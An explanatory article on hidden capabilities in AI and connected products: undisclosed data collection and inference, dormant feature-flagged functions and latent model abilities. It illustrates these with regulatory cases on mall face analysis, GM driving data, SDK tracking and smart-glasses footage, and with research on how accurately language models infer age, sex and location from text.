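# Hidden capabilities in AI products and how oversight can detect them

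## What counts as a hidden capability in an AI product?

A hidden capability is anything a shipped product can collect, infer or do that its provider has not clearly told users about. AI products are prone to hidden capabilities because a single app usually combines parts from several makers: the provider's own code, other companies' software components, one or more trained models, and servers that the user never sees. Any of these parts can do more than the screen shows. For example, an app may send data to a company not named anywhere in the app, or contain a finished function that the provider has not yet switched on.

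Security engineers use a narrower term, *Hidden Functionality*. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, uses it for functions that appear in neither the documentation nor the specification and that users and administrators cannot reach through an obvious interface. This definition fits backdoors well but AI features less well, because the maker of a face model may describe every output in a manual for programmers while the people in front of the camera are told nothing. A better test for an AI product is whether the provider told its users about the capability.

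### One app, four kinds

Suppose a photo-filter app draws sunglasses or cat ears on the user's face. To place them, the app runs a face model, a trained program that finds the eyes, nose and mouth in each frame. The provider bought the model from a supplier, and it also outputs an estimate of the person's age. The filter doesn't need this estimate, and nothing on the screen shows that the model produces it.

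A product makes an undisclosed inference when it derives a fact about a person, such as their age, identity or mood, without clearly telling them. If a phone app estimates a user's age this way, the inference occurs as soon as the app computes the number, even if the number never leaves the phone and no other part of the app reads it.

Suppose the app also sends the estimate, or the photo itself, to an advertising company without clear notice. This is undisclosed collection, in which a product takes or sends data that users did not clearly know about. An app can upload photos without deriving anything from them, and it can also derive a great deal from photos without uploading anything.

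The app stores' privacy summaries focus on data collection. Apple's *App privacy details on the App Store* defines "collecting" data as sending it off the device in a way that lets the developer or its partners access it for longer than the request requires. Data processed only on the device needs no entry, but if the app derives something from that data and sends the result off the device, the developer has to consider the result separately. Google also exempts data that stays on the device, as well as data held only in memory to answer a request and end-to-end encrypted messages. The filter app could therefore estimate every user's age on the phone and still have a compliant store label that does not mention age.

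A third possibility is that the app's installation package contains a working function that groups photos by the person in them, along with the model it needs, but the provider keeps it off. This is a dormant feature, meaning working code or models that are present in a released product but not switched on for users. Developers call the practice "dark launching", which *How the adoption of feature toggles correlates with branch merges and defects* (2020) describes as releasing a partial feature into the live product in a disabled state and later making it available by changing a switch.

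Finally, the provider adds a caption writer, which passes each photo to a general-purpose model. Given the right question, that model might also guess where someone took the photo or how old the person in it is. Such an ability, which nobody designed or advertised, is a latent capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model would need further training. It also requires the behaviour to hold up across similar questions and small changes of wording, so a single lucky guess is not enough.

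### Can it, does it, and did anyone tell the user?

Disputes about AI products often confuse three questions: whether the product can do something, whether it does it, and whether the provider told users about it. The answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Google's app store shows answers to the first and third questions side by side. An app's permissions list is based on technical information about what the app can access, such as the camera, while its Data safety section is based on what the developer declares. Google notes that the two may differ for innocent reasons. For instance, the app may use camera images only on the phone, or collect data through a route that permissions don't govern. A camera permission with no declared photo collection therefore doesn't prove concealment. The two lists can also agree when a developer is being dishonest, because neither records what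 the app actually sends.

It is harder to predict what a trained model will do from what it can do than it is with ordinary code. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's capabilities from its propensities, which are its systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways. In the paper's mathematical treatment, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability. With a propensity such as risk aversion, success is likely only within a middle range, because both too much and too little do harm. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone, so a test of capabilities alone does not establish how a model tends to behave.

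A product adds another layer. Even a model with both the ability and the tendency does nothing until the app's code gives it an input, and afterwards the code determines whether the output goes anywhere. West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025), in *Impressively Scary*, ran into exactly this limit. They took real vision models out of two social media apps and let 21 interviewees try them on their own faces. The interviewees had not known what the models put out or when the apps ran them, and had expected AI to work on things they gave the apps deliberately, such as posts and likes. But the researchers also had to tell them that they did not know what the apps used the outputs for. (The interviewees came from one university's mailing list, so the study documents the misunderstanding without measuring how common it is.)

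The same caution applies to the invented app. Finding the age output in the face model shows that the app can estimate age, and watching the model run on a live camera image shows that it does. A claim that the provider chooses advertisements by age remains an allegation until there is evidence of what happens to the estimate next.

### Hard cases

Suppose the filter app's privacy policy mentions age estimation in a single clause thirty paragraphs down. The provider has published the fact but may not have clearly told users. A reasonable test is whether a person using the filter in the ordinary way would learn of the estimate before the app makes it. By that test the capability is still hidden, although the clause weakens any charge of deliberate concealment. Apple's privacy label rules include a similarly demanding standard. A developer may leave certain data off the label only if, among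 other conditions, users can plainly see what the app collects and choose to provide it each time. Legal requirements may be looser or stricter.

Face detection for autofocus need not be a hidden capability, even if the provider never mentions it. Many cameras detect faces in order to focus on them, and they usually draw a box around each one. Google's *Face detection* describes a ready-made component for detecting faces, which runs on the device and "does not recognize people". It returns the position, size and tilt of a face. An autofocus that uses it derives nothing about the person beyond the presence of a face, and the box on the screen makes the function obvious.

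Whether a capability counts as hidden depends on how the product uses it and whether the user knows. For example, Google's face detection software has an optional classifier that scores whether a person is smiling, and Google treats a score of 0.7 or more as a likely smile. If a user chooses a camera mode that waits for a smile, the capability isn't hidden. An app that stores the scores as a record of the user's mood without telling them is making an undisclosed inference, even though it uses the same software.

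People often confuse two kinds of face analysis. *How Does Facial Recognition Work?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes facial recognition, which compares two face images, from facial characterisation, which sorts a single face by age, gender or emotion. The age estimate in the filter app is characterisation, while the dormant photo-grouping function would need recognition. To do this, it would compute a faceprint, a list of numbers derived from a face, which software compares with other such lists to judge whether two images show the same person.

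A case close to the invented app is hard to classify under European law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 16*, part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, treats sorting people by age or sex from biometric data as "biometric categorisation", but excludes purely ancillary features that cannot work without the main service. It gives photo filters on social networks as a possible example of such a feature. An age output that the filter does not need seems to fit that exception poorly, though the recital does not cover this point.

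Some systems could also reveal personal traits that nobody asks them for. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to predict personal attributes from faceprints, the lists of 128 or 512 numbers that two widely used recognition models produce for each face. Of 113 attributes, 39 passed a threshold of 90% accuracy, with common and rare answers counting equally. Another 35 passed when only the most confident half of the predictions was kept. Age, hairstyle and glasses were among the easy ones, although faceprints are meant only to tell people apart. By the boundary above, this is not quite a latent capability, because someone had to train an extra classifier to extract the attributes. But the information is in the faceprint, so a company that stores faceprints could build such a classifier years later without taking new photos.

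The caption writer is the purer example. Its general-purpose model could estimate age if asked, but the app only asks it for captions, so the provider has no actual practice to disclose. By this definition, every product with a general-purpose model has countless hidden capabilities, so the term should not be used as an accusation. The category is still useful for oversight because the provider could turn the latent capability into an undisclosed inference by adding one line to the instructions it sends with each photo. This would require no new model or app version, and the user would probably notice nothing.

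### Where the processing happens and who can look

An on-device model is an AI model that is stored and run on the user's own phone or computer. In server-side processing, the app sends the photo or question to the provider's computers, which run the model and return an answer. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) lists better privacy, operation on a poor connection, and no cloud computing costs as reasons for developers to prefer on-device models. Face analysis is a typical use. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that most on-device models in iPhone apps did visual tasks such as reading text or detecting faces, including in apps outside the photo and video category. Many products now combine on-device and server-side processing. Apple Intelligence, for example, handles many requests on the device and sends complex ones to Apple's servers.

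Much of an app's code comes from elsewhere. A software development kit, or SDK, is a package of ready-made code that a developer builds into an app to provide advertising, analytics, login or crash reports. The face model in the filter app could easily have come in one. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026), which links 99,722 Android apps to 246 SDKs, calls them an "often hidden" layer of the mobile ecosystem. Apple holds developers responsible for the data that SDKs in their apps collect.

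Dormant features usually depend on feature flags, which in a consumer app are remote settings that let the provider turn a function on or off without a new release. Flags are a common engineering tool. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, traced them through the history of two large open-source programs, Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and GitLab, a platform for software developers. In August 2025 Kubernetes had 155 active flags and GitLab had 403. Half of the Kubernetes flags lasted longer than about two years, and half of the GitLab flags lasted longer than about six months. Teams in both projects added flags faster than they removed them, and some flags stay because nobody remembers why they exist. Neither program is a consumer AI product, so these figures can't be used to estimate how common dormant AI features are, but they show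 why a switched-off function in an app is poor evidence that the provider plans to use it.

What outsiders can learn depends on their access. With black-box access, as *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines it, an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access also includes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the intermediate results of a computation). The same paper uses "outside-the-box" access for code, documentation, data and internal test results. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access and adds a grey-box level, in which an investigator has logs and the provider's standing instructions to the model but not the model itself. It also defines access by what investigators can obtain, regardless of their job. That suits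 consumer products, where one person may have different access to different parts. For example, a researcher who extracts the face model from the filter app has its weights but can only query the caption model on the server. Most third-party assessments of the most advanced general-purpose systems rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

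### What each kind leaves behind

The kind of hidden capability determines where the evidence is, and so which method has a chance of finding it.

| Kind | Where it shows | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed collection | Data leaving the device | Network traffic analysis: recording what the product sends, and to whom |
| Undisclosed inference, on the device | A model file in the app, and its outputs while the app runs | Static analysis (reading the code and files), then dynamic analysis (observing or triggering the running program) |
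| Undisclosed inference, on a server | Differences in how the product treats people, if the provider uses the inference | Paired tests: comparing outputs for inputs that differ in one attribute only |
| Dormant feature | Unused code, models and screen text in the installation package | Static analysis |
| Latent capability | The model's answers, and only when someone asks | Black-box probing: giving the system inputs and observing its outputs |

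The wrong method can give false reassurance. If the filter app's age estimate stays on the phone, a week of recording its traffic would find nothing, which would show only that the app does not send the estimate. Reading the code and running the program also provide different evidence. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) studied 25 mental health apps and found that the code of 24 contained tracking components their privacy policies did not mention. Running the 20 apps that could be tested showed that 19 contacted trackers their policies did not name.

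Server-side inference is the hardest case in the table to detect. If the provider estimates a user's age on its own servers and just stores the result, the app looks and behaves the same as one that makes no estimate, and an outsider could tell them apart only from the provider's records.

Probing can't prove that a capability is absent. Terhörst and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their faceprint tests. If their classifier could read an attribute, the information was there, but if it failed, the pattern might be missing, too complex for that classifier, or too rare in the data. Likewise, testers who ask a chatbot a hundred questions and get no guess about their age can't conclude that it is unable to guess.

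## How do undisclosed capabilities get into shipped products?

Undisclosed capabilities reach users by at least five routes:

- A provider releases a function early and keeps it switched off.
- A supplier's component does more than the product needs, or more than the buyer realises.
- A company gathers data for one purpose and later uses it for another.
- A product sends content to a server because the model runs there, and the provider keeps a copy.
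- Someone makes an engineering mistake, such as storing a value that the program should have thrown away.

A single product can combine several of them, as did the touch-screen directories that Cadillac Fairview, a large Canadian property company, ran in its shopping malls in 2018. *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia, gives an unusually full account because the investigators obtained the supplier's database and contract, as well as records from a directory.

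### Functions that ship switched off

Developers release code behind feature flags partly because a new version of a phone app can take weeks to reach everyone, while a change to a flag takes effect the next time the app contacts the provider's server. The provider can turn a function on for one user in a hundred, watch for crashes, and turn it off if something breaks. By the time everyone has the function, the code may have been on their phones for months. An app store reviews the version that contains the code, but it doesn't normally review the app again when the flag changes.

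The Canadian commissioners found a function of this kind in the malls' free Wi-Fi, as an option in a supplier's service rather than a flag in a phone app. The supplier, Aislelabs, could work out which "zone" of a mall a phone was in from the signals that several access points received. (The Eaton Centre in Toronto had 29 zones.) Visitors who logged in also gave their name and email address. The option would have attached the zone data to these named accounts, turning rough counts of anonymous phones into records of where particular people had walked, but Cadillac Fairview had not activated it.

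The commissioners' preliminary conclusion, based partly on what the two companies had told them, was that Cadillac Fairview was linking locations to accounts. They withdrew it only after Cadillac Fairview clarified that it was not and Aislelabs confirmed this. The company's privacy policy may have contributed to the confusion, because it asked visitors to agree to "special location-based offers" that the company did not make.

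The commissioners then asked Cadillac Fairview to promise a clear notice on the log-in page and an easy way to opt out if it ever switched the option on. It refused, calling the recommendation speculative. Dormant features are generally difficult to regulate because a regulator has no improper use to correct until the feature is activated, and the provider can then start collecting data within minutes.

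### Components from suppliers

The face analysis in the same malls came from another supplier, Mappedin, which provided the directories' software. Each directory had a camera behind the protective glass at the edge of the screen, where visitors would not easily notice it. At first, no software used the cameras. Mappedin installed face-analysis software for a test in June 2017, removed it that December, and ran it in 12 malls from 31 May to 31 July 2018. The public found out by accident, when a visitor to a Calgary mall photographed a directory displaying lines of code, including the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer", and posted the picture on Reddit.

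The software first looked for a face in the camera's view and held an image of it in memory for a few milliseconds. A program called FaceNet computed a faceprint from the image so the system could tell people apart when several stood at one screen. The system also estimated the person's gender and the probability that they belonged to each of eight age bands. It then overwrote the image.

Cadillac Fairview told the investigators that the system kept only anonymous estimates of age and gender and could not recognise faces, but records from one directory showed that it had also sent Mappedin's servers a faceprint for each face, with a tracking number, the time, and the identity of the mall, directory and camera. Mappedin's database held 5,061,324 faceprints. The commissioners found no evidence that either company had used them to identify anyone. They did not know how many people the faceprints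 came from, although Warburton (2020) reported for Reuters that Cadillac Fairview had collected data on 5 million people. The system gave a new tracking number to anyone who walked away and came back, so one shopper could account for several faceprints.

Cadillac Fairview, the buyer, wanted the demographic estimates and called the project a pilot. Its contract with Mappedin mentioned webcams but not face analysis. Judging by what it first told the investigators, the company may not have known that the system used recognition software and stored the output.

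Visitors knew less, because stickers on the mall doors gave "safety and security" as the reason for video recording, and the relevant passage of the privacy policy came about 2,300 words into a 5,000-word document. The commissioners concluded that Cadillac Fairview should have asked for express consent before capturing anyone's face. The company disagreed, though it had already switched the software off. It later deleted the faceprints it did not need for legal purposes, and it paid no penalty.

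A component can also send data to its maker. Apitor, a Chinese company, sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14, with a free companion app. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that Android users had to enable location sharing before they could connect a toy. The app included a software development kit called JPush, which allegedly began sending children's precise location to JPush's servers once the app was on the phone, and JPush's developer could use the data for any purpose, including advertising.

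Any SDK in an Android app runs inside that app and shares the permissions the user gave the app. A parent who allowed location access so that the robot would connect also gave it to JPush, a company the parent had probably never heard of.

The Justice Department brought the case for the FTC in September 2025, and Apitor settled. The order requires Apitor to notify parents and get their consent, and to make sure third-party software in its products complies with US children's privacy law. It also sets a $500,000 penalty, which Apitor must pay only if it lied about its finances.

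Courts have not ruled on the facts in several bigger disputes about SDKs. According to the digital rights group EFF, the Texas attorney general alleges that the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity secretly collected driving data through an SDK in other companies' apps. Security Boulevard's *Allstate Violates Drivers’ Privacy, Texas AG Alleges* (2025) also reports the claim that Arity paid millions of dollars to have the software placed in the apps. Allstate says its data collection complies with all laws. A trial judge dismissed the case because the companies lacked sufficient ties to Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed divided on that question in May 2026.

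Two newer suits involve SDKs that developers get for free. *San Diego County sues AppLovin over adult ads shown to children* (Rijo, 2026) describes the county's allegation that AppLovin, a mobile advertising company, collected data from minors despite protective settings on their devices. AppLovin's policies state that it does not knowingly serve ads to children. A few days before that suit, AppLovin had sued a rival, Unity, alleging that it harvested data through a free tool that developers add to their apps and trained models on the data to predict AppLovin's bids in ad auctions. AppLovin makes the claim about models "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but has no first-hand knowledge of it. *AppLovin sues Unity over alleged data collection through its Ad Quality SDK* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reports that Unity called the accusations a dominant company's attempt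 to intimidate a competitor.

### Data reused for a second purpose

General Motors (GM) collected driving data through OnStar, a connected-car service that began in 1996 as a way to reach help in an emergency. The following account comes mainly from the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, which GM settled, so these are the agency's allegations.

A program that the FTC calls Task A ran on the OnStar module in GM vehicles and recorded each vehicle's position every three seconds from the moment the driver started the engine. GM first ran it on a limited number of vehicles for internal purposes, but by 2018 GM's privacy assessments listed external "data monetization" as its main purpose. To meet a contract with one outside company, GM expanded the program from about 500,000 vehicles to about nine million. The data went almost instantly to Wejo, a British company that licensed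 it to others for uses such as analyzing outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops.

A second program, Task B, ran only in the cars of drivers enrolled in a feature called Smart Driver. It recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seat belt use. GM presented Smart Driver as a way for drivers to assess their own driving, with badges and "streaks". GM also sold the records to Verisk and LexisNexis, two companies that compile reports on consumers for insurers. Many drivers learned of the reports only after an insurer had refused them, cancelled their policy or raised their premium.

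Enrolment usually took place at the dealership. One screen offered both maintenance alerts and Smart Driver with a single "I Accept" button, so a driver who wanted low-tyre warnings had to accept the driving tracker too. The summary at the end listed the notifications but not Smart Driver. Drivers who tried to decline OnStar's terms saw a warning that they would lose all services, including automatic crash response. Some models from 2019 on had a setting that stopped location collection, but it was off by default and GM did little to publicise it.

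GM stopped selling driver data to Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and ended Smart Driver that June. The FTC bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it, for 20 years, to get drivers' express consent before collecting most connected-car data. The final order, dated 14 January 2026, also prohibits GM from using interfaces that manipulate or deceive users (Freeman and Bowling, *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, 2026).

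In May 2026, GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in penalties in a California settlement that still needed court approval. It had made about $20 million nationwide from selling data to Verisk and LexisNexis, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), which also gives the penalty figure. The state's investigators found that GM had told customers in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data. They concluded that Californians' premiums had not risen, probably because state law forbids insurers to set rates from driving data. GM responded that the settlement concerned a product it had discontinued in 2024 and reinforced steps it had already taken on privacy (Quartz, 2026).

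GM added the second use to a sign-up screen. Other companies change a default or revise their terms for existing users, and the FTC has warned that doing so quietly may be deceptive.

Data can also pass to a new owner with its own purposes. When Wejo went bankrupt, its assets went to the consulting company Jacobs, which signed its own agreement for GM's data on the same day. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, planned to auction its platform and the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts on 1 December 2026. More than 2.1 million of these accounts belonged to registered minors. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), 42 attorneys general opposed the sale because it had no safeguards for these users, who could not have known when they wrote their chats who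 might later own them.

### Content sent to a server

Products that run their models on servers have to send the user's content there, which makes it easier to use that content for other purposes. Smart glasses, for example, can't run a large vision model on their small processors, so they send an image to a server whenever the wearer asks what they are looking at. The server needs the image only briefly to answer the question. But the provider can keep the image, have people label it, and use the labelled image to train the next model, all without changing anything the wearer sees or hears.

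Several 2026 lawsuits accuse Meta of using footage from its AI glasses to train its AI. *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) alleges that thousands of workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, reviewed and labelled the footage. The *Stearns v Meta Samasource and Luxottica complaint* (2026) goes further and alleges that the glasses' true purpose is to obtain private video and audio that Meta could not otherwise get, including for training.

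The suits draw on reporting by two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, in February 2026. *Feeding the beast* (Hong, 2026) recounts that workers at Sama in Kenya told the reporters they had seen footage of people undressing and using the bathroom. An amended complaint of 31 August added people who never wore the glasses but appeared in other people's recordings. These bystanders are in a worse position than the owners because they have no account or privacy settings, and the light on the glasses shows them only that the camera is recording.

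Meta disputes the allegations. It told Hong that if people use Meta AI, "we may review that data to help improve our products", that many other companies do the same, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. The plaintiffs have yet to prove in court what Meta kept, whether it trained models on the footage, or whether it told owners and bystanders enough.

### Plain mistakes

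Regulators rarely conclude that a capability was an accident, since the law they enforce is mostly about what the company told people. But the Cadillac Fairview report includes findings that are hard to explain except as accidents. Before the 2018 launch, the company recorded sixteen one-hour videos at two malls to calibrate the face analysis. Three of them also had sound, which face analysis does not need.

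The investigators also found a store of faceprints. The directories needed a faceprint only while someone stood at the screen, yet the software sent every one to Mappedin. Mappedin could not tell the investigators why, because the person who had written the code no longer worked there. It described the server holding the faceprints as decommissioned, but the investigators noted that the server could easily be restarted with all the data intact. A programmer may have saved everything the software produced to make testing easier, and then left it that way. The commissioners did not establish this, but it is a common way for software to end up keeping more data than anyone intended.

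Nobody used the faceprints, but until the company deleted them, anyone who gained access to the server could have compared them with photographs of known people.

### Why companies stay silent

Competition can fail to remove a hidden feature, even if customers dislike it and a rival could advertise a product without it. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) showed why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. They studied costly add-ons that firms don't mention when they sell the main product, such as expensive ink for a cheap printer, but their reasoning can be adapted to data.

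Suppose an app costs $2 a year per user to run, and its provider can sell each user's data for $3. Half the users don't know about the sharing. The other half value the lost privacy at $3 too, so they switch the sharing off, which costs them $0.60 in time and trouble. The provider therefore earns an average of $1.50 per user from data. Competition pushes the price down until providers just cover their costs, so the app sells for $0.50 a year.

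A rival now launches an honest app at $2 and explains what the other app does. A user who learns this from the rival is better off keeping the cheap app and turning off the sharing, for $1.10 in all, than switching. The rival has paid to educate customers who take the discount elsewhere, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". Until someone informs them, unaware users give up $3.50 a year in money and privacy, and part of that funds everyone else's discount.

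If only one user in ten is unaware, the result changes:

| | Half the users unaware | One in ten unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the app that sells data | $0.50 | $1.70 |
| Total cost to an informed user, including $0.60 of trouble | $1.10 | $2.30 |
| Price of the honest app | $2.00 | $2.00 |

In the second case, informed users prefer the honest app, so hiding the feature is no longer profitable. In general, hiding a feature remains profitable when the share of unaware users exceeds the cost of avoiding the feature divided by what the feature earns. Here the threshold is 0.60 / 3, or 20%.

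The free SDKs fit this pattern fairly well, if the allegations about them are true. A developer gets a useful component for free, or is even paid to include it, while the supplier makes its money from data. GM fits less well, because the model depends on informed customers being able to avoid the hidden feature easily, and GM's drivers risked losing crash response if they declined OnStar's terms. When avoidance is that hard, an honest rival should be able to win over informed customers. That didn't happen, probably because few drivers knew about the hidden feature, rival carmakers had little reason to raise the subject, and hardly anyone chooses a car by its data terms.

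A second incentive is that finding another use for existing data costs very little. In the mall directories, the camera already captured the face and the software already computed a faceprint, so estimating age and gender took little extra computation. GM at one point amended its contract with Wejo so that Wejo's customers also received the radio station playing in the car. The cars were already sending data, so GM could add the station without installing anything a driver would see. The $20 million that GM made over about four years is modest for a carmaker, and a new use that earns so little is worthwhile only if it is cheap to add.

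Companies have privacy reviews that should catch these additions. A typical review begins with a form on which the product team states what data it will collect and why, and the reviewer checks whether that purpose is acceptable. The reviewer is likely to miss anything left off the form. The expert Cadillac Fairview hired also relied on incomplete information. He worked from parts of the program's code and several letters about the case, and concluded that the stored age and gender estimates were anonymous. The commissioners rejected his conclusion because his study did not consider all the data the system had collected, which they had found in Mappedin's database.

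GM's internal assessments accurately recorded the commercial purpose, and its compliance programme required it to tell customers how it would use their data and who might receive it. GM sold the data anyway, without disclosing the purpose on the screen in the dealership. Better reviews would not have solved this problem, because the reviewers already knew the purpose.

### Telling concealment from drift and error

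Undisclosed capabilities can get into shipped products through deliberate concealment, drift or error. In concealment, people at the company know what the product does and choose to hide it from users. In drift, uses accumulate one at a time, each for a reason that seemed sensible to someone, and nobody updates what the company tells users. In an error, nobody decided to add the capability. All three can affect users in the same way, but errors call for better engineering, while concealment calls for penalties and outside checks.

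The best evidence that a capability was included by error is that nobody uses its data. Mappedin's faceprints had no buyer and no function after the visitor left, and the supplier couldn't explain them. The same malls gave visitors no notice for a different reason. Cadillac Fairview knew that it was estimating their ages and argued, even after the investigation, that it had no duty to tell them because the estimates were anonymous. That looks more like a self-serving reading of the law than a plot, although the company could easily maintain this reading because visitors could hardly see the camera.

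Payment is evidence that a company knew about a capability, because contracts have to describe what is being sold. GM's agreements with Verisk and LexisNexis listed the drivers' names and addresses along with the driving events. Task A may have started as drift, when GM extended a program for internal use, but by 2018 the new purpose was in GM's own documents. The FTC also alleges that GM told dealers to describe Smart Driver as a kind of maintenance notification. Ignorance is a poor explanation when a company describes a program accurately to its business partners but misleads its customers about it.

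The allegations against the dating site OkCupid are the clearest case of active concealment. According to the FTC, a company with no business relationship to OkCupid asked for user data because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. OkCupid gave it unrestricted use of nearly three million user photos, along with location and other information. When a news story revealed this, OkCupid told users and reporters that it was not involved with the company. The FTC also alleges attempts to obstruct its investigation. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* identifies the recipient as Clarifai, a facial-recognition company that received the photos in 2014. Clarifai says it has deleted the photos and the models it trained on them. OkCupid settled in 2026 without a fine, and the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

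A company's response to a discovery is useful evidence of intent, but weaker than documents from before the discovery. An incorrect denial can be honest if the company doesn't understand its supplier's software, as may have been the case with Cadillac Fairview. Code history can also help. San Diego County alleges that AppLovin removed a child-protection signal from its code. If the county can prove this, a dated removal would be much stronger evidence of a decision than if the signal had never been there. In the Apitor case, the FTC did not say in its announcement whether anyone at the toy maker knew what JPush collected. The plaintiffs' claim about the true purpose of Meta's glasses has a similar gap, because the workers' accounts, if accurate, establish that people reviewed the footage but not why Meta built the system that way.

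The published cases can't show how common each explanation is, because regulators tend to choose cases with many victims, and a harmless mistake that an engineer notices and fixes rarely becomes public. In two of the cases, a mall visitor's photograph drew attention to Cadillac Fairview and a newspaper's reporting drew attention to GM, but it took official investigations to obtain the database of faceprints and GM's privacy assessments. The FTC had to go to court to get the information it wanted from OkCupid.

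## What can a general-purpose model infer that nobody advertised?

Someone created the hidden capabilities in Cadillac Fairview's malls and GM's cars by writing code or signing a contract, but latent capabilities can arise without anyone deciding to add them. A general-purpose model can often guess a person's sex or country, and less reliably their age or income, from ordinary text, photos or speech.

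### Where the ability comes from

The filter app's face model estimates age because someone trained it on faces labelled with ages. A language model needs no such labels. It learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, and who wrote a passage affects which words are likely. People complaining about their commute probably mention trams more often in Melbourne than in Houston, so a model that learns this link predicts better. The same link makes a mention of trams a clue to the writer's city.

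*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains of always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where this otherwise unusual turn is common. Names can also hint at age. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) notes that Deborah and Linda suggest an older person, and Jayden and Chloe a younger one.

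A provider may not know how well its model infers personal attributes such as age, income or health. To find out, it would need to test the model on people whose attributes it already knew, and repeat the test for each attribute, language and model version. According to Staab and colleagues, safety work in 2023 concentrated on offensive, dangerous or biased answers, and most of the models they tried did not refuse to profile people.

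### How to read an accuracy figure

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and asked nine language models to guess eight attributes, including sex, income, location and place of birth. The best results were about 85% accuracy with one guess and 95% with three. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. The researchers did not know who the writers were, so they made the answer key by reading the profiles themselves. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, on attributes for which they could find evidence.

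Whether a score is impressive also depends on what someone could achieve without reading anything. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, of whom 880 are right-handed, and a model guesses each user's handedness from their messages with 90% accuracy. A program that answers "right-handed" every time scores 88%. The model's lead is 20 correct answers in 1,000, and in a test of 100 people it would be two, which could easily be luck. The 90% also fits two very different models:

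| | Correct on the 880 right-handers | Correct on the 120 left-handers | Accuracy | Average of the two groups' accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "right-handed" | 880 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| Model A | 870 | 30 | 90% | 62% |
| Model B | 790 | 110 | 90% | 91% |

Model A has learned little and misses three out of four left-handers. Model B finds nearly all of them but also labels 90 right-handers as left-handed, so almost half of its "left-handed" answers are wrong. A useful report of such a test therefore gives the base rate (the score from always guessing the largest group) and the error rate for each group.

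*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) recounts a privacy dispute in which John Abowd, then chief scientist of the US Census Bureau, treated the accuracy of race and ethnicity guesses as proof that the published 2010 census data left people highly exposed. A rule that assigned the majority race or ethnicity provided a baseline for those guesses, because it used only statistics about the general population.

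A third measure is calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Of the guesses a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Calibration matters because a company might act only on the confident guesses. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge writers' ages from their prose. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. The models that made the worst mistakes stated 73–88% confidence. This was a small case study, and one passage was deliberately written in a style that suggested the wrong age, so the results show that confidence can mislead but not how often.

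Better guesses about individuals don't guarantee better estimates for groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) added language models' guesses of race from names to a standard method that uses surnames and neighbourhoods. The combination predicted individuals' race better than a recalibrated version of the standard method, but its estimates of differences between groups were more biased than the original method's, partly because of the recalibration.

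### Guesses from text and profiles

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also reported their age, sex and country. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves directly, then asked Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model, to guess all three from the rest. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 information from 263 profiles on X, starting with names only and then adding the short biography, three posts and the profile photo. (They used an older model, GPT-4o, for the step with photos.) Set against the base rates, the two studies' results work out as follows:

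| Material | Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT histories | Country | 43% | 81% |
| | Sex | 66% | 76% |
| | Age, in four brackets | 40% | 52% |
| X profiles | Sex | 56% | 94% from names, 98% from everything |
| | Race or ethnicity, in five groups | 34% | 69% from names, 85% from everything |
| | Age, in six brackets | 24% | 35% from names, 58% from everything |

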